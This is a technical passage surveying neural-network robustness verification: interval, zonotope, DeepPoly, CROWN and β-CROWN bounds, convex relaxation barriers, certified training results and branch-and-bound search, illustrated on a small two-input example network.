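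Later in 2018, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) presented DeepZ, which uses the parallelogram and similar enclosures for sigmoid and tanh. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97% in an average of 133 seconds.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The parallelogram is loose because its upper and lower sides must be parallel. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction in DeepPoly. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores two numbers, l and u, along with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound that may refer only to earlier neurons.

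For an affine step, both expressions are the weighted sum itself. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the upper line of the triangle, and the lower expression is α·z, with α equal to 0 or 1. DeepPoly uses the slope that leaves the smaller area between the lines. The area is u·(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l·(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so DeepPoly sets α to 0 if u is at most −l and to 1 otherwise.

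To compute the number u for a neuron, DeepPoly starts from its upper expression and works backwards through the network. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by that neuron's upper expression, and each one with a negative coefficient by its lower expression. This is back-substitution. It stops when only inputs remain, and then inserts their bounds. In the small network:

y = h1 + h2
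≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)
= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3

The choices are reversed for the lower bound. Here u = −l, so DeepPoly uses slope 0, which gives y ≥ 0 and the range [0, 3]. With slope 1, the lower bound would be y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2.

If we insert the bounds of h1 and h2 at the first line, we get 4, as with intervals. The bound is tighter if we wait until the x2 terms have cancelled. A verifier can also stop partway, at an earlier layer, and insert the bounds there, which is faster but less precise.

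The last step has a closed form, which *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives for several distance measures. For inputs within L-infinity distance ε of an example x0, the maximum of A·x + b is

A·x0 + b + ε·(the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A)

For the small network, x0 is (0, 0), ε is 1, A is (1, 0) and b is 2, so the result is again 3.

Keeping both lower lines of the triangle would be more precise, but the number of expressions could grow exponentially. Even in the small network, y would have four lower bounds: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. An expression with p such neurons would have 2^p lower bounds.

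The choice of expression to bound also matters for classifiers. In their running example, Singh and colleagues extend this same small network with a second hidden layer and two class scores:

o1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) + ReLU(h1 − h2) + 1
o2 = ReLU(h1 − h2)

DeepPoly puts o1 between 1 and 5.5 and o2 between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the network always predicts class 1. But if DeepPoly starts back-substitution from the difference o1 − o2, the shared term cancels and the result lies between 1 and 4. The difference is therefore always positive, so the network always predicts class 1.

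Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to image rotations, which they describe as a first. They divided the range of angles into small parts and verified each separately, because the rotated images do not fit well into one box.

### CROWN, a near-twin of DeepPoly

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN shortly before DeepPoly was published. For ReLUs, CROWN uses the same upper line, family of lower lines and backward substitution as DeepPoly, and writes the substitution as a product of matrices. Both methods choose a lower slope of 0 or 1 to minimize the area between the upper and lower lines. Their published rules differ only when u equals −l, where CROWN picks 1 and DeepPoly picks 0. This occurs in the small network, so CROWN's rule gives [−2, 3].

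The two papers come from different traditions. Singh and colleagues use the terminology of abstract interpretation, cover max-pooling and account for rounding errors. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly adjust ε and recompute the bounds to find the largest ε at which they can prove robustness.

CROWN generalises an earlier method, Fast-Lin, whose upper and lower lines must be parallel, as in the zonotope's parallelogram. On the small network, Fast-Lin's lower bound is 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 = x1, so it gives the same range as zonotopes, [−1, 3]. Zhang and colleagues found that, on large ReLU networks, CROWN's free choice of slope let it certify distances 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, in roughly twice the time.

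CROWN also handles sigmoid and tanh by bounding each curve between two straight lines. Where the curve bends downwards, any tangent lies above it and the line joining its ends lies below it, and the reverse holds where it bends upwards. If the interval contains both parts, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and touches the curve to the right of 0, while the lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve to the left of 0. CROWN can compute sound bounds for these networks in polynomial time, although verifying them exactly may be undecidable.

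### Choosing slopes by gradient

Choosing between 0 and 1 by area takes no account of what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Suppose a network computes

y = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(0.5·z1 + 1)

with z1 between −2 and 2. The second neuron is always active, so only the first needs a relaxation, and the lower bound is

y ≥ α·z1 − 0.5·z1 − 1 ≥ −1 − 2·|α − 0.5|

Slopes 0 and 1 both give −2. Slope 0.5 gives −1, which is the true minimum.

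Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for good slopes automatically with a method now called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a poor choice can make the bound looser but never false. The lower bound on the output is a function of all the slopes:

L(α) = the minimum of the linear lower bound over all allowed inputs x

The program increases L by projected gradient ascent, as in a PGD attack, but it adjusts the slopes rather than the input and keeps each slope between 0 and 1. In the example above, α starts at 0, where the derivative of L is +2, so the program raises α towards 0.5. To tighten an upper bound, the program adjusts the slopes to decrease the bound.

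One could also find the best bound by solving a linear program with the triangle relaxation of every ReLU. If the bounds l and u of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same result as this linear program, though gradient steps might not reach them. But α-CROWN can do better, because l and u also depend on the slopes in earlier layers. It can improve l and u together with the output bound, while a linear program must treat them as constants. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN's bound quickly becomes tighter than that of the linear program built from the original hidden bounds. They report that α-CROWN can also be 10 to 100 times as fast as solving such a program.

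### Results on the small network, and the cost

In the small network, the lower bound with slopes α1 and α2 is −2 times the larger of the two. Gradient steps therefore move both slopes towards 0, where the bound is 0. Changing the slopes cannot improve the upper bound, because both hidden neurons have positive weights and the upper bound uses only their upper lines.

The table also lists how the work for layer k grows when each layer has n neurons and the zonotope has g symbols.

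| Method | Range of y | Work for layer k |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | n² |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | n²·g |
| DeepPoly (lower slope 0) | [0, 3] | k·n³ |
| CROWN (lower slope 1) | [−2, 3] | k·n³ |
| α-CROWN | [0, 3] | k·n³ per gradient step |
| Exact | [0, 2] | |

None of these methods proves that y stays below 2.5, although all except intervals would prove that it stays below 3.5. Reluplex's bound tightening proved the 2.5 bound without a split because it also assumed y ≥ 2.5 and worked backwards from that assumption. The passes described here use only the input set.

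The number g starts at the number of inputs and grows by one for every unstable ReLU, so in a deep network with many unstable neurons a zonotope can take about as much computation as back-substitution. It takes less if most neurons are stable. Zhang and colleagues put CROWN's total work for a network of L layers at the order of L²·n³, which is only a few million multiplications for an ACAS Xu network. On networks with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core.

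*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies back-substitution as the main bottleneck in DeepPoly and moves it to GPUs. They suit the task because nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, which they also do when training networks. The bounds of neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute them in parallel, and it can process many input sets as one batch. The usual algorithms for linear programs are much harder to run in parallel.

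### Bounds in the 2026 competition

Several of the best-placed tools at VNN-COMP 2026 relied on these methods, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN and α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues describe a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the question. It came ninth of 13 even though it never splits a case and ran without a graphics processor. It attempted every benchmark, unlike some of the lower-placed tools.

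PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third using several kinds of zonotope. It splits the input set on small networks and the phases of ReLUs on larger ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists PyRAT in third place, running on a machine without a graphics processor. A new version of the competition's property format allows properties that relate several inputs or several networks. Zonotopes suit such properties because two networks that receive the same input can share its symbols, which may cancel when the verifier compares their outputs.

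CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came sixth in 2026. It passes batches of zonotopes through the network on a graphics processor and splits both inputs and neurons. It also uses the unsafe set to shrink the input set by repeatedly enclosing the inputs that could still be counterexamples.

The same idea proves the property of the small network without a split. The first pass gave y ≤ x1 + 2, so an input with y ≥ 2.5 must have x1 ≥ 0.5. On this smaller input set, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line of each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. A second pass then gives

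y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

which is below 2.5, so no counterexample remains.

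## Why do the bounds fail on networks that are safe?

Zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN could not prove in a single pass that y stays below 2.5 in the small network, because their best upper bound was 3. They lose precision because they relax each unstable neuron separately.

### Where precision is lost

The triangle relaxation allows y = 3 at the input (1, 0). There z1 and z2 are both 1, so both hidden neurons should output 1, but the upper line h ≤ 0.5·z + 1 lets each output 1.5.

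The triangle contains every weighted average of points on the ReLU's graph, including z = 1, h = 1.5, which lies three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). These endpoints come from the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1) for neuron 1, and from (−1, 1) and (1, −1) for neuron 2. Each neuron's error therefore relies on a different mixture of inputs, and no single mixture produces both errors. Any mixture that averages to (1, 0) can use only inputs with x1 = 1, where both neurons are active and h1 + h2 is exactly 2.

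A relaxation that treats the two neurons together can add the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which closes the gap. The separate ranges of z1 and z2 are not enough to derive this constraint, because they describe a square that includes the corner (2, 2), where the sum would be 4. The pairs (z1, z2) that can occur fill only a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). If both neurons are active, h1 + h2 equals z1 + z2, which is at most 2 in the diamond. If at most one is active, the sum is also at most 2, because neither neuron's output can exceed 2.

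The errors grow with width. If we place 100 copies of the small network side by side, give each its own inputs and add up their outputs, the true maximum is 200 and the triangle bound is 300.

The errors also grow with depth. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron ReLU(y − 2.5), which is never active because y is at most 2. A verifier that has only derived the bound y ≤ 3 computes a range of −2.5 to 0.5 for the neuron's input, so it treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes it too. The neuron's upper bound is then 0.5 instead of 0, and a weight of 10 in the next layer increases the error to 5.

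### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that better algorithms for choosing the lines around each ReLU can help only up to a limit. They described most of the existing fast verifiers, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, in one framework. These methods keep the affine steps exact and replace each activation with a convex region around its graph.

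The framework also covers methods that work with the dual of the linear program, a second optimization problem whose feasible solutions each give a valid bound for the original. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxed problem. This holds even if one takes the dual of the exact problem, before relaxing anything. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can therefore give a tighter bound than the linear program with the tightest possible triangle around every ReLU. This limit does not apply to some other approaches, such as relaxations based on semidefinite programming.

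Salman and colleagues computed this limit to find out how much it matters. Layer by layer, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, then solved one more for each incorrect class. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Even α-CROWN can't improve on the resulting bounds without splitting cases, because each hidden bound was already as tight as possible under the triangle relaxation.

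The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists within distance ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this error and a verifier gives an upper bound.

| Training | ε | Attack (PGD): at least | Mixed-integer solver: at most | Best triangle relaxation: at most | Faster dual method: at most |
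|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual method's own bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The complete mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, run with a one-hour limit, proved that the network trained on adversarial examples has a robust error of at most 34.37%. The best triangle relaxation could only prove a bound of 61.59%, so it failed on at least 27% of the test images even though the network is provably robust on them. The relaxation's extra computation lowered the bound by only 10 percentage points compared with the faster dual method.

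Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest distance at which they could prove robustness, using ten images from each of two datasets. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the nearest counterexamples PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the proved distance. PGD may have missed closer counterexamples, which would account for some of the gap, but this cannot explain the 27% of images above, where a complete solver had confirmed robustness.

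Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table has bounds close to the true values. The training procedure for that row had minimized the same bounds that the verifier later computed.

### Relaxing neurons together

Singh and colleagues responded to the barrier in 2019 with k-ReLU, the method behind the verifier kPoly. It encloses the joint behaviour of a group of up to k unstable neurons in a single convex region. For a pair, this region is the smallest convex set that contains the behaviour under all four combinations of phases. In the small network, every point in that set satisfies h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

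*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that k-ReLU verified 506 input regions on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, compared with 316 for RefineZono, which relaxes neurons separately. The amount of computation grows quickly with k, because a group has up to 2^k combinations of phases and there are many possible groups. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. PRIMA, published in 2022, reduces the computation per group by approximating the smallest convex set instead of computing it exactly.

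Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way past the barrier that still relaxes one ReLU at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output h only to its weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates h to each of the separate inputs that make up z. In the small network, two of the resulting inequalities are

h1 ≤ 1 + x2
h2 ≤ 1 − x2

Both inequalities hold because x1 is at most 1 and neither right-hand side is ever negative. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, and 2 is the exact maximum. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but the verifier can quickly find one that the current solution violates and add only that one. The fast version of the method proved more than the best possible algorithm limited by the barrier. It still loses some precision in later layers, because it uses only each input's range and ignores how the inputs depend on each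 other.

Joint bounds still take a lot of computation. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), existing methods compute them for every activation neuron, solve mixed-integer programs, or need to split cases first. The paper proposes using a heuristic to pick a small set of neurons and computing joint bounds only for those. Some verifiers instead add joint constraints, known as cutting planes, during a search over cases.

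### A barrier for every convex relaxation

With enough computation, one could relax a whole layer at once. Even this does not always give exact bounds, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
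output = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

where the next layer builds the absolute values from ReLUs. The input (−1, −1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. But no input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1. If a relaxation handles one layer at a time, its constraints on later layers can't remove the false point. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as we like.

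Constraints that span several layers can fix this example, but they fail again if we insert layers that pass their values on unchanged. Mao and colleagues show that, for any fixed fraction below 100%, a relaxation that covers only that fraction of the layers at a time fails on some network. A relaxation that covers all the layers at once is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh. The proofs are formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

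A verifier that relies on convex relaxation alone therefore cannot be complete. If the verifier also splits the input set, the bounds become exact once every part stays convex through all the layers. In the worst case, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more parts than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

### Which functions can a network compute and still be easy to bound?

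Many different networks compute the same function, and some are much easier to bound than others. The absolute value |x|, for instance, equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, intervals give each term the range [0, 1] and the sum the range [0, 2], though the true range is [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives

|x| ≤ (0.5·x + 0.5) + (−0.5·x + 0.5) = 1

which is exact, and it is exact for every other interval of inputs too.

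*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions can be represented by a network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every input box. With the triangle relaxation or DeepPoly, such a network exists for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, such as |x|. With intervals, some of these functions have no such network. With joint relaxations, one exists for every piecewise linear function of one variable, convex or not.

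The triangle relaxation already fails on a function of two variables, the maximum of x1 and x2, which a network can compute as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). For inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Every other ReLU network for this function also gets an inexact bound on some box. Adding the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which uses x2 separately and not just the difference x1 − x2, gives exactly 1.

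The condition "on every input box" is essential. If we only care about one box and already know the answer, we can build it into the network. In the small network, we can replace the output y by

2 − ReLU(2 − y)

This does not change the output, because y never exceeds 2. But now even intervals give the exact range. They bound y between 0 and 4, so 2 − y is between −2 and 2, its ReLU is between 0 and 2, and the final range is [0, 2]. Mao and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that every network has an equivalent one with exact bounds over a given input set. The construction can't be used for verification, because building it requires knowing the exact bounds already.

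The limits are less severe if a small error is acceptable. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range, on every box. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, some valid specification about those points is impossible to prove with intervals. The results are compatible because the 2020 theorem is about a network chosen to suit the function, with some error allowed, while in the 2021 theorem the specification is chosen after the network is fixed. Neither theorem provides a way to train an accurate network with tight bounds.

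### Certified training

Certified training looks for such networks by including the verifier's bounds in the quantity that training minimizes, the loss. For each incorrect class i, let m_i be a lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of class i, over all inputs within distance ε of a training example. The certified loss is

L_ver = log(1 + the sum of e^(−m_i) over all incorrect classes)

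The loss is small when every m_i is well above 0, which means the bounds prove robustness at this example. Training therefore changes the weights to make the network more robust and its bounds tighter.

In the simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the m_i. Early in training, the bounds are so loose that training on them directly is unstable. The original procedure starts with the ordinary loss on unchanged examples and gradually shifts to L_ver, while ε grows from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data.

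Training with intervals, the loosest bounds in the previous section, has produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations such as CROWN's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. The other is that training with intervals makes the intervals themselves tighter, while training with other relaxations does not.

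The price is accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training must find weights that keep even crude bounds tight, and this rules out many accurate networks. Newer methods relax the requirement by mixing in adversarial training, which uses the loss L_adv at the worst input that an attack finds. L_adv is never above the true worst-case loss, and L_ver is never below it. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the two:

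α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

With α = 1 this is pure IBP training, and with α = 0 it is adversarial training. SABR has a similar effect because it propagates only a smaller box, around the input that the attack found, through the network. Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but the final proofs are still sound because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

Melis and colleagues compare these methods at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This ε is two steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves robustness. Their own method, AD-CERT, replaces L_adv with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

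| Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.67% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |

The adversarially trained network may well be the most robust of the five. A strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. The "about 0%" figure comes from only these ten images.

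In AD-CERT, lowering α increases standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but it collapses once the bounds become too loose. Comparing two methods at a single setting can therefore be misleading. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead searched for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy that each method can reach, using 300 training runs per method and task. At ε = 2/255, SABR generally gave the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, all the methods gave broadly similar results, including plain IBP from 2018. Much of the apparent progress at this distance therefore came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned older ones.

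Kaulen and colleagues also found that published accuracies are too high. Researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the trade-offs were always worse.

Even networks trained for verification can be slow to verify. Verifying the study's MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which settings were best.

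Kaulen turned this difficulty into Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026. It uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images for each network, again with 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has larger photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
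| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The benchmark itself contains ten images per network, chosen to range from checks that took under ten seconds to checks that timed out.

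At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the narrower one. The images on which verification timed out could be safe or unsafe, so the wider network is robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of the test images, and the narrower one on between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

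## How do verifiers combine bounds with case splitting?

Verifiers combine bounds with case splitting by alternating between them, a method called branch and bound. Fixing a neuron's phase removes the error that an unstable neuron adds to the bounds. These errors are why bounds alone fail on the small network. A tight bound can settle many combinations of phases at once, which helps on large networks, where there are too many cases for splitting alone. Branch and bound dates from 1960 and is now the core of α,β-CROWN.

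### The algorithm

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y stays below a threshold. It keeps a list of branches, each of which is the original problem with some extra assumptions. The list starts with one branch that has no extra assumptions.

1. Take a branch from the list and compute an upper bound on y over it.
2. If the bound is below the threshold, the property holds in this branch, so drop it.
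3. Otherwise, run the network on a few inputs from the branch. If one of them violates the property, return SAT.
4. If none does, split the branch in two, for example by assuming that an unstable neuron is active in one half and inactive in the other. Put both halves on the list.
5. When the list is empty, return UNSAT.

For the small network and the property that y stays below 2.5, the search runs as follows:

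| Branch | Linear upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no assumptions | x1 + 2 | 3 | split neuron 1 |
| neuron 1 inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| neuron 1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split neuron 2 |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| both active | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

As in the DPLL(T) search, three branches cover all four combinations of phases. The first split leaves the bound at 3 in the active half, because neuron 2's upper line still allows h2 to be 1 at the input (1, 1), where z2 is 0.

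The method is sound because every input in a branch lies in at least one of its two halves, so the proved branches together cover the whole input set. It is complete for ReLU networks because each split fixes the phase of one more neuron. After at most n successive splits, no unstable neuron remains and y is affine. Bounding y is then a linear program, whose solution either proves the branch or gives a counterexample. In the worst case, the search ends with 2^n branches.

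A verifier can also stop early and still give a sound result, because the largest bound among the current branches is a valid bound on y over the whole input set.

### Earlier verifiers as special cases

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes Reluplex and Planet as forms of branch and bound. A verifier of this kind has to choose which branch to take next, how to split it and how to compute bounds. The paper compares the two solvers with a method of its own, BaBSB:

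| | Next branch | Split | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | no priority | phase of the ReLU it has repaired most often | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u for each unstable ReLU |
| Planet | no priority | phase of a ReLU, with no rule for choosing it | triangle relaxation, built once |
| BaBSB | the one with the worst bound | range of one input | triangle relaxation, rebuilt in every branch |

Reluplex solved 79.26% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within two hours each, while BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour each. On a subset of these properties, BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per branch, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but its tighter bounds left far fewer branches to examine. Much of the gain came from rebuilding the relaxation. A variant with the same phase splits and triangle relaxation as Planet still did much better because it recomputed l and u for every neuron after each split.

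### Splitting the inputs

BaBSB divides the input set instead of fixing phases. A smaller box gives tighter bounds on z1 and z2, and therefore tighter lines around each ReLU. In the small network, splitting the range of x1 proves the property with three boxes:

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 and z2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 3 |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2.67 |
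| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 2.4 |

Halving the range of x2 first would have been worse, because both halves would have a bound of 2.67 and the search would have to continue in each. BaBSB uses a fast, loose bound to estimate the result of splitting each input, then splits the one with the best estimate. On a subset of the ACAS Xu properties, this reduced the number of branches about tenfold compared with always halving the longest side.

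Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would give 2^3072 boxes. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that earlier rules for splitting inputs were either too slow for networks with this many inputs or ineffective on convolutional ones, and introduces a rule for splitting ReLUs instead. Input splitting also has no fixed limit, since a box can be halved forever. The search finishes if the property holds with some margin, but the number of splits depends on the size of that margin.

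### β-CROWN: using the split conditions

The completeness argument above assumes that the bound uses every constraint that defines a branch. In the branch where neuron 1 is active, CROWN can replace the neuron's relaxation with h1 = z1. But it cannot use the constraint z1 ≥ 0, so it still bounds y over the whole input box, including inputs outside the branch. A linear programming solver can use this constraint, but it is much slower.

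The condition makes no difference to the proof that y stays below 2.5, so consider another property of the small network. Let x1 lie between 0.2 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and suppose the verifier has to prove that y stays above 0.3. The true minimum is 0.4. If the verifier has split both neurons, it gets these lower bounds:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y | Bound without the conditions | Bound with them |
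|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | no such input |

Without the conditions, three branches remain unproved and there is no neuron left to split. (CROWN could prove this particular property without any splits by using a lower slope of 1 for both neurons, but in larger networks the same difficulty arises where no choice of slopes is enough.)

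Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the conditions to the bound using Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimization under constraints. In the second row, the branch assumes that z2 is at most 0. For any number β ≥ 0, the product β·z2 is then also at most 0, so adding it to y can only make the result smaller:

y ≥ x1 + x2 + β·(x1 − x2) = (1 + β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2

This inequality holds throughout the branch, and its right-hand side is easy to minimize over the whole box. The minimum is −0.8 for β = 0, −0.2 for β = 0.5 and 0.4 for β = 1. If a branch assumes that a neuron is active, the verifier subtracts β·z instead.

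In the last row, y is 0, and adding both conditions with the same β gives

y ≥ β·(z1 + z2) = 2·β·x1 ≥ 0.4·β

which grows without limit as β grows. No real output can be larger than every number, so the branch must be empty.

In a deep network, β-CROWN adds one multiplier β for each split neuron when the backward substitution reaches that neuron's layer, then adjusts the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent after a few steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation and all the split conditions. This bound is exact when every unstable neuron has been split, so branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete.

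Because β-CROWN solves no linear programs, a GPU can process many branches in one batch. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. An older verifier that used linear programs and the same splitting rule processed about 1,000 branches per property in an average of 2,368 seconds, and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN processed about 510,000 branches in an average of 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. β-CROWN's rate was more than 2,000 branches per second and the older verifier's was less than one, although they ran on different hardware. The method from *Fast and Complete*, which also used CROWN on a GPU but left out the split conditions, timed out on 17%.

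Splitting can also overcome the convex relaxation barrier. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, CROWN or DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 1% of 200 test images. PRIMA, which relaxes neurons jointly, proved it for 44.5%, and β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%.

### Choosing which neuron to split

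Some splits help far more than others, because the relaxation error differs from neuron to neuron and later layers enlarge or shrink it. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the final bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate.

Filtered smart branching (FSB) checks these estimates before splitting. It takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds that each split would produce, and chooses the split that improves them most. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118 seconds, its average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000, and its timeouts from 6% to 3%.

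Another approach trains a second neural network to choose which neuron to split. This cannot make the verifier unsound, because a poor choice only makes the search longer. When linear programs computed the bounds, a trained network cut the average number of branches from about 1,021 to 565.

### Cutting planes

No splitting rule can prevent exponential growth when many neurons each contribute a small error. The previous section's example has 100 copies of a small network side by side. Their outputs add up to at most 200, but the triangle bound is 300. To prove that the sum stays below 250, a verifier must lower the bound from 3 to 2 for at least 51 copies in every final branch. Each copy needs three branches to lower its bound, so a search that splits on neuron phases ends with 3^51 branches, about 2 × 10^24.

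A cutting plane avoids this by adding an inequality that is true of the network but not of its relaxation. In the small network, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is one. It can enter the bound through a multiplier γ between 0 and 1, as a split condition does:

y ≤ h1 + h2 + γ·(2 − h1 − h2) ≤ 3 − γ

With γ = 1, the bound is 2. Adding one such inequality per copy lowers the total bound for all 100 copies from 300 to 200 without any splits.

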